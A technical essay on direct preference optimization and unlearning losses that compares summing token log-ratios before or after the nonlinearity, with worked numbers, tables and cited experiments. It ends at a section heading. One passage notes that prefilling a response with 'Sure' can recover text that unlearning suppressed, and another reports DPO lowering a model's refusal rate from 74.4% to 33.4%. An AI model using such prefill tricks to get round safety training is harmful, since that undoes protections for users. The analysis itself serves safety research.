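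Length-normalised DPO usually uses a much larger beta to compensate for the averaging. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tunes a small Llama model with the usual summed DPO loss and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with the length-normalised loss, using a beta of 5.0 for the OLMo model. Because that beta multiplies an average, a 50-token response gets the same loss as it would under the summed version with a beta of 0.1. At 500 tokens, the equivalent beta is 0.01.

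*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts a beta of 0.05 for whole responses by multiplying it by a typical response length, computed from the training pairs. The two versions then agree only when both responses have that length. If both responses are ten times as long, a fatal token's coefficient inside the nonlinearity is a tenth of its usual value.

The practical effect of the division is clearest in unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing particular text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a rejected response and applies the logistic curve once to its total log-ratio. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that NPO did worse on short texts, scoring 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. The score measures forgetting by how closely the model matches one retrained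 without the unwanted text, and 1 is the best score.

SimNPO, an alternative to NPO, drops the reference model and averages the log-probabilities before applying the nonlinearity. On the full set it scored 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO, and the models retained other abilities almost equally well.

SimNPO makes two changes at once, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The effect is easier to isolate as beta goes to zero, because the curve straightens out and NPO reduces to plain gradient ascent, which pushes down the probability of the unwanted text. SimNPO reduces to the same procedure with each text weighted by one over its length. Fan and colleagues tested this limiting case, combined with training on text to retain, and found that the length weights still helped. Averaging first can therefore bring a benefit that doesn't depend on the nonlinearity. But this benefit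 came from giving short texts more weight, which is the opposite of what a safety trainer needs when worried about one bad token in a long answer.

### The rescaled step-first loss

Jensen's inequality also leads to a step-first loss that stays close to the sum-first one. The sum $S$ is the average of the numbers $T r_1, \dots, T r_T$, so for any convex $f$

$$f(r_1 + \dots + r_T) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(T r_t)$$

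*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) derives this bound for image generators, where it allows training on one randomly chosen denoising step at a time. The right-hand side multiplies each log-ratio by the number of steps, applies the curve, and averages the results.

The bound is exact for D because its log-ratios are all equal, so every term is $f(-10) = 10.00$. For C, the bound is $(f(-100) + 9f(0))/10 = 10.62$. The plain step-first loss is also an upper bound when $f$ is logistic, since multiplying out $\prod_t (1 + e^{-\beta r_t})$ gives $1 + e^{-\beta S}$ plus other positive terms, but it is a loose one. For a ten-token response whose token probabilities training hasn't changed, the plain step-first loss is 6.93, while the sum-first loss and the rescaled version are both 0.69.

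The excesses of the four forms at beta = 1 are as follows. The last column adds 90 unchanged tokens to C.

| Loss | C | D | C with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-first | 9.31 | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Mean-first | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Step-first | 9.31 | 6.20 | 9.31 |
| Rescaled step-first | 9.93 | 9.31 | 9.99 |

The rescaled loss is much sharper than the plain one, because multiplying the log-ratios by $T$ has the same effect as multiplying beta by $T$. With ten tokens and beta = 0.1 it behaves like a plain step-first loss with beta = 1, and the gap between C and D is back to 50%. At beta = 1 it behaves like beta = 10, which is why the gap in the table is only 7%. In a 500-token response with beta = 0.1 the effective value is 50, and a log-ratio of −0.1 is already on the nearly straight part of the curve. For long responses the rescaled loss is close to

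$$\beta \sum_t \max(0, -r_t)$$

This adds up the drops in probability and ignores the gains, so gains elsewhere can't cancel a bad token. But it hardly distinguishes one large error from many moderate ones. Resisting cancellation and giving extra weight to concentrated errors are therefore separate properties, and a step-first loss can have much of one and little of the other.

The bound is also loosest when gains and losses cancel. In the earlier example, where nine gains exactly offset one token at −10, the sum-first loss is 0.69 and the rescaled loss is 10.00. A low upper bound guarantees a low sum-first loss, but the converse does not hold.

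## Which tokens the gradient corrects

Gradient descent uses the slope of a loss, not its value. A loss can give a response a very poor score and still do little to correct the token at fault if its slope is just as steep at every harmless token. The relevant quantity is therefore each token's gradient weight.

For a sum-first loss, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(S) = f'(S) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

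The reference model drops out because it is frozen. The logistic loss has slope $f'(x) = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta x)$, and descending the slope reverses the sign, so the weights are

$$\text{sum-first:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-\beta S) \ \text{ for every token}$$

$$\text{step-first:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-\beta r_t) \ \text{ for token } t$$

The sigmoid factor is 0.5 when its log-ratio or sum is zero. It approaches 1 as that value becomes very negative and 0 as it becomes very positive. In DPO, the margin between the preferred and rejected responses replaces $S$. In Saini and colleagues' token-by-token form of the DPO gradient, one shared sigmoid multiplies every term, and the update raises the probability of the preferred response's tokens and lowers that of the rejected response's tokens.

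At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so both orders give every token a weight of $\beta/2$ and the first update is identical. The updates differ only once the log-ratios have moved, which can take a while. Fan and colleagues tracked NPO, the sum-first unlearning loss, and found that most of its weights were still close to their starting value in the first epoch.

### Compensation

Suppose one token in a 100-token response has a log-ratio of −10 and the other 99 each have a log-ratio of +0.2, so the log-ratios sum to +9.8. With beta at 1, the sum-first loss gives every token a sigmoid factor of about 0.00006, including the bad one. The step-first loss gives the bad token a factor of 1.00 and each of the others 0.45.

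A sum-first loss can produce this example by itself. Suppose one token's log-ratio starts at −10 and the other 99 start at zero, and each can move independently at a speed equal to its gradient weight. Under the sum-first loss, all 100 rise at the same rate. Once each has gained 0.2, the sum has gone from −10 to +10 and the gradient weight is almost zero, but the bad token is still at −9.8. Under the step-first loss, the bad token reaches zero by the time the others reach 2.3.

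Beta makes a large difference. The table gives the sigmoid factors for the original example and the bad token's share of the total weight. It includes the rescaled step-first loss, which multiplies each log-ratio by the number of tokens before applying the curve.

| Loss | Beta | Bad token | Each other token | Bad token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-first | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 1.0% |
| Step-first | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.2% |
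| Rescaled step-first | 1 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 | nearly 100% |
| Sum-first | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.0% |
| Step-first | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Rescaled step-first | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 7.8% |

In a response of this length, compensation weakens the sum-first loss's correction of the bad token, but at a typical beta of 0.1 the correction keeps more than half its initial strength.

The problem returns in longer responses. If 499 tokens have each gained only 0.1 and one is at −10, the sum is 39.9 and the sigmoid factor at beta = 0.1 is 0.018. In preference pairs, a fall in the rejected response's likelihood can also compensate for the bad token, because it widens the margin. Suppose the preferred response contains the token at −10 and is otherwise unchanged, while the rejected response has a total log-ratio of −60. The margin is then 50 and the factor at beta = 0.1 is 0.007, so the loss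 barely corrects the preferred response even though it has become 22,000 times less likely.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) describes the general problem. DPO's gradient weight goes to zero once the margin is wide enough, whatever the absolute probabilities. If both responses have lost probability by then, the loss does nothing to raise them again.

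A batch normally contains some responses whose weights are still near 0.5, and a response with a weight of 0.00006 contributes almost nothing to the gradient by comparison. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, does not correct this imbalance. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) remark in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which introduced NPO, that AdamW is in practice insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. That would help if every response in the batch had the same tiny weight, but not when the weights differ this much.

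### Dilution

The step-first loss keeps correcting the bad token but doesn't concentrate on it. With beta at 1, the token gets 2.2% of the total weight, only a little over twice the 1% it would get under equal weighting. The same limit on the logistic slope that capped the penalty for a concentrated error also limits a token's weight. However bad a token gets, its weight is at most twice that of a token that training hasn't changed. In a 1,000-token response with 999 unchanged tokens, the bad one gets 0.2% of the weight.

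At beta = 1, the rescaled loss gives the bad token nearly all of the gradient, but only because the other 99 tokens have gained. Multiplying each gain of 0.2 by 100 puts those tokens far out on the flat part of the curve. If they were at zero, each would get a factor of 0.5 and the bad token's share would be 2.0%. If each had lost 0.2, all 100 tokens would have a factor of almost 1, and the bad token's share would be back to 1%.

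Applying the nonlinearity to each token separately therefore prevents gains on other tokens from cancelling an error, but with a logistic curve it doesn't make the error dominate the update. That also requires a curve whose slope keeps growing, such as the exponential, which is sensitive to noise for the same reason.

These shares count only the weights, but tokens with equal weights do not get equal updates. The model turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, so the gradient is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the token. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions and for a given weight, the size of one token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples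 of $1 - p$.

This can greatly reduce dilution. Suppose the 99 good tokens in the example have gone from a probability of 0.80 to 0.98, while the bad one is close to zero. Each good token's gradient is then about 0.023 times as large as the bad one's. If we add the gradients' sizes and ignore their directions, the bad token accounts for about 31% of the sum-first update instead of 1%, and about half of the step-first update instead of 2.2%. If the good tokens are less predictable, say at 0.61, its shares fall to about 2.5% and 5%.

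Reinforcement learning experiments show the same imbalance. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, sorting tokens into four bands of probability. Updating only the tokens below 0.25 changed the model's probabilities in much the same pattern as updating all of them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% as large as the full one, against 50% for tokens above 0.8. (A part can be larger than the whole because the gradients of different tokens can cancel.)

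So a sum-first loss can direct much of its gradient to an unlikely token without any information about that token's importance. This is a fair objection to the dilution argument, but it doesn't help with compensation, because multiplying 0.00006 by a gradient forty times larger than the neighbours' still gives a tiny number.

A dominant token can also interfere with the training of other tokens. In the puzzle experiments, more than half of the tokens with probabilities above 0.75 in successful answers moved in the wrong direction after an update, because the updates for unlikely tokens changed parameters that all the tokens share. When Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of unlikely tokens, a smaller model's performance on the puzzles improved by 35.9%. A loss that makes one catastrophic token dominate would presumably risk the same side effect.

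### When one suppressed token protects the rest

The discussion so far covers good responses, which training should make more likely. NPO suppresses a harmful response by applying the logistic curve to $-S$, which pushes down the probability of every token with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\beta S)$.

Suppose the harmful response begins with "Sure", and training has driven that token's log-ratio to −20 while the others remain at zero. With beta at 1, the sigmoid factor falls to 0.000000002 for every token because the response's total probability is now tiny, so the loss almost stops correcting any of them. But anyone who makes the model start with "Sure", for example by typing the word at the start of its response, gets the rest with the same probability as before training. A step-first loss gives "Sure" a factor near zero but keeps a factor of 0.5 on each of the other tokens, so it continues to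 suppress them.

At beta = 0.1, the sum-first factor is 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value, so suppression continues more slowly. Three suppressed tokens at −20 would bring the factor down to 0.002 and nearly stop suppression.

The $1 - p$ rule suggests that training is likely to put much of the reduction on one token, at least when the response is fluent. The first word of an answer is often uncertain, while later words may follow almost automatically. If the logits at each position could move separately, the change in a token's log-probability would grow roughly with the square of $1 - p$. The log-probability of a first word with a probability of 0.5 would then fall about 2,500 times as fast as that of a later word with a probability of 0.99. As the first word becomes less likely, its gradient grows, so its log-probability falls even faster.

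NPO's vanishing weight addresses a problem with gradient ascent, the older method, whose constant weight keeps pushing the model away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues tested both on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general abilities and left it producing gibberish. For the simpler case of logistic regression, they proved that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The vanishing weight limits this drift, but a sum-first loss has only one such weight for the entire response.

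Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, gave each token its own. Their method, token-wise NPO (TNPO), applies NPO's weight to each token's log-ratio separately, which produces the gradient of a step-first loss. On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B and 5% of the data to forget, they measured how much knowledge of the unwanted and the remaining texts the model still held:

| | Unwanted texts (lower is better) | Remaining texts (higher is better) |
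|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.50 |

TNPO forgot more than NPO and did less damage with both models and all three amounts of data that Wang and colleagues tried. This is the most direct comparison of the two orders in unlearning, but the methods also differed in beta, which was tuned separately and set to 0.5 for NPO and 4 for TNPO. With those values, TNPO's weight on a token falls to 12% of its starting value once the token has become half as likely. NPO's weight falls that far once the whole response has become 256 times less likely, which can happen through a single token or through each token in a 50-token answer losing about 10% of its probability. The results are therefore useful for choosing between two well-tuned methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the order of aggregation, because the methods also stop in different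 places.

However, NPO does better than TNPO on TOFU's standard test of forgetting, which compares the model with a retrained one. In the same setting, NPO scored −10.0 and TNPO −32.1 on the paper's logarithmic scale, where higher is better. TNPO's score was the same as before any unlearning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and prefer their method because it preserves more of the model's other abilities.

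They also tested a simpler rule that weights each token by a power of its current probability and uses no reference model. It did about as well as TNPO (0.005 on the unwanted texts and 0.47 on the rest), and they recommend it by default. Limiting each token's update separately may well matter more than applying the logistic curve to log-ratios.

### Failures that both orders share

The preferred response can lose probability even while DPO is working as designed, because the loss rewards only the margin. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

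$$\Delta_w = C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta_l = C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that contains the shared weight. The margin changes by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$, the preferred response falls by $0.5C$ and the rejected one by $2.5C$. The margin has grown by $2C$, and both responses have become less likely.

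On a dataset of summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell with Llama-3 8B and rose with Mistral 7B. The rise is also worrying if the rejected responses are unsafe, because the model has become more likely to produce them.

Tokens that the two responses share cause much of the entanglement. Yuan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", the correct one gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were often nearly parallel.

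Their analysis applies to a pair of warfarin answers that differ only in the dose, "5" (correct) or "50" (wrong). If each later word is likelier after the correct dose than after the wrong one, a DPO step raises the probability of "5", leaves the probabilities of the words before it unchanged, and lowers those of the words after it. The correct response as a whole becomes less likely, even though its decisive token becomes more likely.

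Saini and colleagues found that leaving the most frequent token types out of the DPO score made the two gradients less parallel at every checkpoint they measured. Leaving them out changes which tokens contribute to the score, but the remaining log-ratios still go into a single sum.

Moving the nonlinearity inside the sum changes the weights of the token gradients but not their directions, so an update to one response can still shift the other's probability in the same direction. How the loss compares the two responses also matters. Nguyen and colleagues use a step-first loss that takes the difference between paired tokens, with an added correction for context. Such a loss still rewards a difference at each position, and that difference can grow even as both tokens become less likely.

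A more direct remedy is to judge each response against the reference model separately, with $f(S(y^w)) + f(-S(y^l))$. In the earlier example, with totals of −10 and −60 and beta = 0.1, the sigmoid factor is 0.73 for the preferred response and 0.002 for the rejected one. The gradient therefore acts mainly to restore the preferred response, although the loss is still sum-first. Experiments with existing losses are consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues compared nine preference losses on Mistral 7B, and the four with an extra term for the preferred response's own log-probability consistently raised it.

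Some failures occur whether the loss sums before or after the nonlinearity. The clearest evidence comes from one-token responses, for which the two losses are identical. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one word to another, with one prompt per run. The preferred word's probability fell in every run, an effect they call likelihood displacement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

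They explain this by the geometry of the model's output layer. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, each vector has two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic, so that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the state in the direction (−1, −1), which makes the model less negative. Adding (−1, −1) to the state lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

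Yuan and colleagues proved instead that, for single tokens, the probability of the preferred one must rise. But their proof assumes that the internal state is frozen and only the output layer is trained, which rules out this mechanism. Their one-word experiment also used opposites, whereas "No" and "Never" are close in meaning. Similarity cannot fully explain the difference, because Razin and colleagues also saw large falls in the preferred word's probability when the pair was "Yes" and "No", though the lost probability then tended to go to variants of that word.

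The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses so that it would refuse unsafe requests more often. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

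Filtering the training data prevented the drop. Each pair was scored by summing the model's internal states over each response and measuring how similar the two totals were, adjusted for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses by this measure also raised the refusal rate more than keeping all the pairs and adding a loss term for the preferred response.

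## Whether a summed loss can still locate the bad token

Under a sum-first loss, every token in a response gets the same gradient weight, so one pair of differently worded warfarin answers gives a model little information about which word was at fault. But models train on tens of thousands of pairs. Commas appear in good and bad answers alike, so some pairs raise their probability and others lower it, while the correct dose appears mostly in good answers, so the increases in its probability accumulate. If this works, training can identify the bad token by comparing many responses, without the loss having to locate it within a single response.

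### Credit from many comparisons

Some of the cancelling happens within a single pair. When the two answers differ only in the dose, as in the earlier example, the pushes on the words before the dose cancel exactly, and the pushes on the words after it partly cancel.

A simplified model illustrates how much the rest of the dataset can help locate the bad token. Each type of token has one score regardless of context, and the scores are fit to 10,000 pairs with a sum-first logistic loss. In every pair, one response chosen at random has an extra comma. In 100 of the pairs the responses also differ in the dose, and people pick the correct one 95% of the time. In the other pairs they pick at random. The comma's fitted score is zero, with a standard error of about 0.02. The gap between the scores of "5" and "50" is near $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9, with a standard error of about 0.5. The dose stands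 out even though 99% of the pairs contain no information about it. In DPO these scores correspond to beta times the log-ratio, so at beta = 0.1 the gap would be a log-ratio difference of about 29.

The model makes the bad token easier to locate than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, it assumes that no harmless text always appears with the correct dose. If every answer with the right dose also ended with the same polite sentence, the labels would fit equally well whether the dose or the sentence got the credit. Second, it pools all the evidence about a token, even though "5" is right for one drug and wrong for another, and a dataset may contain only a handful of pairs about each drug.

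Real preference data have the property the defence needs. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Saini and colleagues studied, the 69 token types that make up over half of all tokens account for 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair share. The researchers also had a reward model rank responses with some of the tokens deleted. Its rankings matched the human labels 67.8% of the time with the full text, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, with the frequent tokens alone. Deleting the frequent tokens gave 61.4%, compared with 56.7% after deleting the same number of tokens at random. A reward model isn't built for text with missing words, so the exact figures are uncertain, but common tokens evidently contain little information about which response people preferred.

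### Outcome labels and step labels

There is also theoretical support for learning from a summed signal. Outcome supervision provides only the total reward of each sequence of steps, while process supervision provides a reward for every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

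Their method looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, using least squares, and then treats those estimates as if they were step labels. With $H$ steps and $N$ sequences, the error in the estimated average reward of a new model is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The total reward must lie between 0 and 1. The constant $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and a possible next step, of how often the pair occurs under the new model to how often it occurs in the training data. If the new model takes a step that the data never contain, the theorem gives no guarantee.

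An estimate could be too high on one step and too low on another and still match the total, which is the obvious threat to such a result. The proof addresses this by using situations that many sequences reach by different routes. What happens after such a situation doesn't depend on the route, so if the error before it varied between routes, no later error could cancel it on every route, and some of the totals would be wrong.

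The theorem limits the error in total reward, which is enough for choosing a good model but not for finding the bad token, because moving the penalty from the dose to a sentence that always accompanies it would change no total. The polynomial factor is also large. Keeping the bound fixed for sequences ten times as long takes 1,000 times as much data, although a better proof might reduce that.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference labels and to DPO. If $V$ is the range of the total reward, the bound acquires a factor of $V e^{2V}$. For DPO they also assume that the optimal model is among the candidates and that beta times the total log-ratio stays between $-V$ and $V$ for every response. Raising $V$ from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 15,000 times looser. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model: once one response wins nearly every comparison, more labels reveal little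 about how much better it is. A token that does enormous damage creates exactly this kind of range, so the guarantee is weakest for the errors that matter most to safety. (Learning that 50 mg is worse than 5 mg is much easier than learning how much worse.)

The paper concedes a more basic problem with applying the theorem to chatbots. When a language model writes token by token, its situation is the whole text so far. Two different texts never lead to the same situation, so the argument about routes does not apply, and coverage has to hold for entire responses. If a model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the training data did, the ratio for the whole response is about 13,800, whereas it would be 1.1 if each step could be treated without its history.

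The improvement for DPO therefore applies to settings such as robotics, where different sequences of actions can lead to the same situation. A neural network reuses what it learns in one context in others, and in practice this may well have the same effect as shared situations, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

### Token credit in trained models

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows the nearly uniform log-ratios mentioned earlier for only one pair of answers, to a question about sorting five numbers. That is weak evidence, and a model that assigns credit poorly among tokens may still judge whole responses well. On held-out pairs, DPO's total log-ratio favoured the preferred response 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for DPO-BMC, the paper's own method, which gives some tokens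 extra weight and also edits the training pairs.

Zhao and colleagues measured how token credit changes during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 2,000 examples and, at 15 points along the way, ranked the tokens in 200 other examples by the size of their log-ratios. Of the tokens in the top fifth early on, only 56% were still there at the end. Chance would give 20%, so the early ranking predicted the final one, but only weakly.

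Se-DPO gives each token a weight that changes during training. In a separate Se-DPO run, the top fifth of tokens by weight overlapped by just 33.6% between the early and final stages. The correlation between the current ranking and the final one rose from 0.49 to 1.0, but the last value had to be 1.0 because it compares the final ranking with itself.

These results partly fit the defence, since credit that depends on many comparisons should take time to settle. With only 2,000 examples, common tokens also have few chances to cancel out. But a settled ranking can still be wrong, and neither measurement compares the top-ranked tokens with the ones a person would blame.

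If comparing responses locates the bad token, better pairs should help at least as much as a better loss. Jiang and colleagues tested both. They had GPT-4 rewrite each rejected response, changing only what was wrong and using the preferred response as a guide. The rewritten version then replaced the preferred response. Separately, they changed the loss to put more weight on the tokens that differ within a pair. The first two columns below give accuracy for Llama-2-7B, and the third gives Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate in a chat test.

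| | Question answering | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| New weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

On all three measures, editing the pairs while keeping the standard DPO loss helped more than changing the weights. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4 writing better answers rather than from sharper contrasts.

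Pairs can also be too similar. Closely matched pairs did harm in the refusal experiment described earlier. Jiang and colleagues found a milder effect when they sorted 60,000 unedited pairs into six groups by how much the two responses differed. DPO's win rate peaked at 10.5% on a middle group, compared with 7.7% on the most similar pairs and 7.9% on the least similar.

### Weights inside the sum

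The commonest repair keeps the single sigmoid and multiplies each log-ratio by a weight:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t w_t^{w} r_t^{w} - \sum_t w_t^{l} r_t^{l} \right] \right)$$

If the weights are fixed numbers, a token's gradient weight is now $\beta w_t$ times a sigmoid factor that all the tokens share. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum of log-ratios is no longer the log of a ratio between two response probabilities, so the derivation of DPO doesn't carry over exactly.

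The harder problem is choosing the weights, and one option is to ask other models. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, train one extra model with DPO and another with DPO on reversed labels. Call their probabilities $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. A token's weight is then

$$w_t = \exp\!\left( \pm\, \mathrm{clamp}\!\left( \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5 \right) \right)$$

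with a plus sign in preferred responses and a minus sign in rejected ones. The clamp replaces values outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5 with the nearest limit. Weights therefore run from 0.61 to 4.5 in preferred responses but only from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones, which leaves little room to emphasise a dangerous token there.

Even so, a classifier judged 96.7% of Llama-2-7B's answers to harmful requests safe after the model was trained on safety preferences with this method, compared with 74.4% after DPO. The helpfulness scores were about the same. A version that needs less compute, which prompts one model to act as harmless and then as harmful, reached only 75.9% on safety.

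TGDPO also uses a separate teacher model to guide the token weights. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with Llama-3-8B, TGDPO won 42.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, while DPO won 40.8%.

Se-DPO, which uses no teacher, won 50.6% in the same test. A small network sets each token's weight from the size of its current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Freezing the weights after a brief warm-up gave only 41.2%, so updating them seems to matter. But on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, Se-DPO scored 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for DPO. In a run with different preference labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and the humanities but between 3.9 and 4.6 on reasoning, coding and maths, where one wrong token can easily ruin an answer.

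Jiang and colleagues' loss also takes its weights from the model being trained. Tokens that appear in both responses keep a weight of 1. A token that differs gets $1 + \min(1/p, 3)$, where $p$ is its current probability, so its weight lies between 2 and 4. In rejected responses, this puts most of the emphasis on the start of an error, because the first wrong token tends to be unlikely and the tokens after it are more likely once it is in place.

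Two other methods compare the responses in a pair, but they treat what the responses share in opposite ways. GAW-PO calculates the gradient of each token in the rejected response and compares its direction with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient over all preferred responses. Tokens whose gradients point in a similar direction get lower weights, because penalising them would undo useful learning. In one rejected answer about chemistry, "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the highest weight is at most 2.7 times the lowest. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 41.02 for DPO, but the DPO run used a learning rate one fifth as high, so the weights may not account for the difference.

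In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) present OTPO, which gives a token more weight when it has a close match in the other response, on the theory that whatever both answers mention is probably relevant to the question. To find these matches, OTPO represents each token by the model's internal state and calculates how to turn one response into the other with the least total change. It also gives the two responses the same total weight. With Llama-3-8B, OTPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.1% to 53.4%. The theory looks risky for safety, however. If a rejected answer adds a sentence telling the patient to take warfarin with aspirin, and nothing in the preferred answer resembles it, OTPO will tend to reduce that sentence's weight.

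Frequent-token masking doesn't require judging individual responses. Saini and colleagues count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give zero weight to any token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% with DPO to 52.8%, slightly above TGDPO's 51.4%. Their published list of 50 masked types includes "and", "or" and the full stop. Changing "or" to "and" in "take a tablet in the morning or at night" doubles the patient's dose, but the mask gives neither word any weight of its own.

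*TLRS-DPO* takes a slightly different approach, keeping the summed DPO loss and adding a separate term based on each token's estimated risk.

### Whether the weights find the right tokens

A weighting method can beat DPO without locating the bad token, for example by balancing the lengths of the two responses or by penalising rejected ones less. Three of the papers include a useful control that gives every token in a response the same weight.

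| Method and measure | DPO | Same weight for all tokens | Method's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO: safe answers | 74.4% | 74.9% | 96.7% |
| OTPO: length-adjusted win rate | 48.1% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| GAW-PO: average of 11 tests at beta = 0.002 | collapsed | 45.7% | 47.8% |

For OTPO, balancing the total weights produced about 85% of the gain. GAW-PO's advantage is clearest at a very small beta, where DPO loses almost all of its performance, but much of that advantage comes from roughly halving the penalty on every rejected token. Choosing which tokens to spare then added 2.1 points on average and 13 points on one coding test, from 62.4% to 75.4%.

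TIS-DPO is the exception, since equal weights did no better than DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, which cut the share of safe answers to 21%. This may be weaker evidence that the choice of weights matters than it seems, because they describe the random weights as lying between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. Random weights between 0 and 1 did far less damage in the GAW-PO experiments, with an average of 44.5%.

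When Dutulescu and colleagues ran TIS-DPO on their own tests, it averaged 41.3, only 0.3 points above DPO. Those tests measured reasoning and knowledge, so this doesn't contradict the safety result. The relevant tokens may be easier to find when the two extra models differ mainly in how harmful they are.

### How far a weight reduces compensation

Even a well-chosen weight leaves the shared sigmoid in place. Take the earlier 100-token response in which one token starts at −10 and the others at zero, each moving at a speed equal to its gradient weight. With beta at 1, correction has practically stopped by the time the weighted sum reaches +10. If the other 99 tokens have a weight of 1, the bad token gets this far:

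| Weight on the bad token | Log-ratio when correction stops |
|---|---|
| 1 (no reweighting) | −9.8 |
| 5 | −7.6 |
| 10 | −4.5 |
| 20 | −1.6 |

The weight makes the bad token move faster, and the other tokens have to gain more before they cancel it. They do eventually cancel it, and with a weight of 5 the bad token is still about 2,000 times less likely than under the reference model. That weight is already above the largest possible in DPO-BMC (4) and TIS-DPO (about 4.5). At beta = 0.1, the correction lasts until the sum reaches +100, and a weight of 5 does much better, bringing the token to −4.0 instead of −8.9.

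This assumes the weight is on the right token. With beta back at 1, putting the weight of 5 on a harmless token leaves the bad one at −9.84, slightly worse than no weighting. Masking 55 of the harmless tokens brings it to −9.6, but if the mask covers the bad token, the loss does not directly correct it. A plain step-first loss would bring the token back to zero without anyone having to identify it, provided the damage shows up in its log-ratio.

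## Preference losses that apply the nonlinearity at each step

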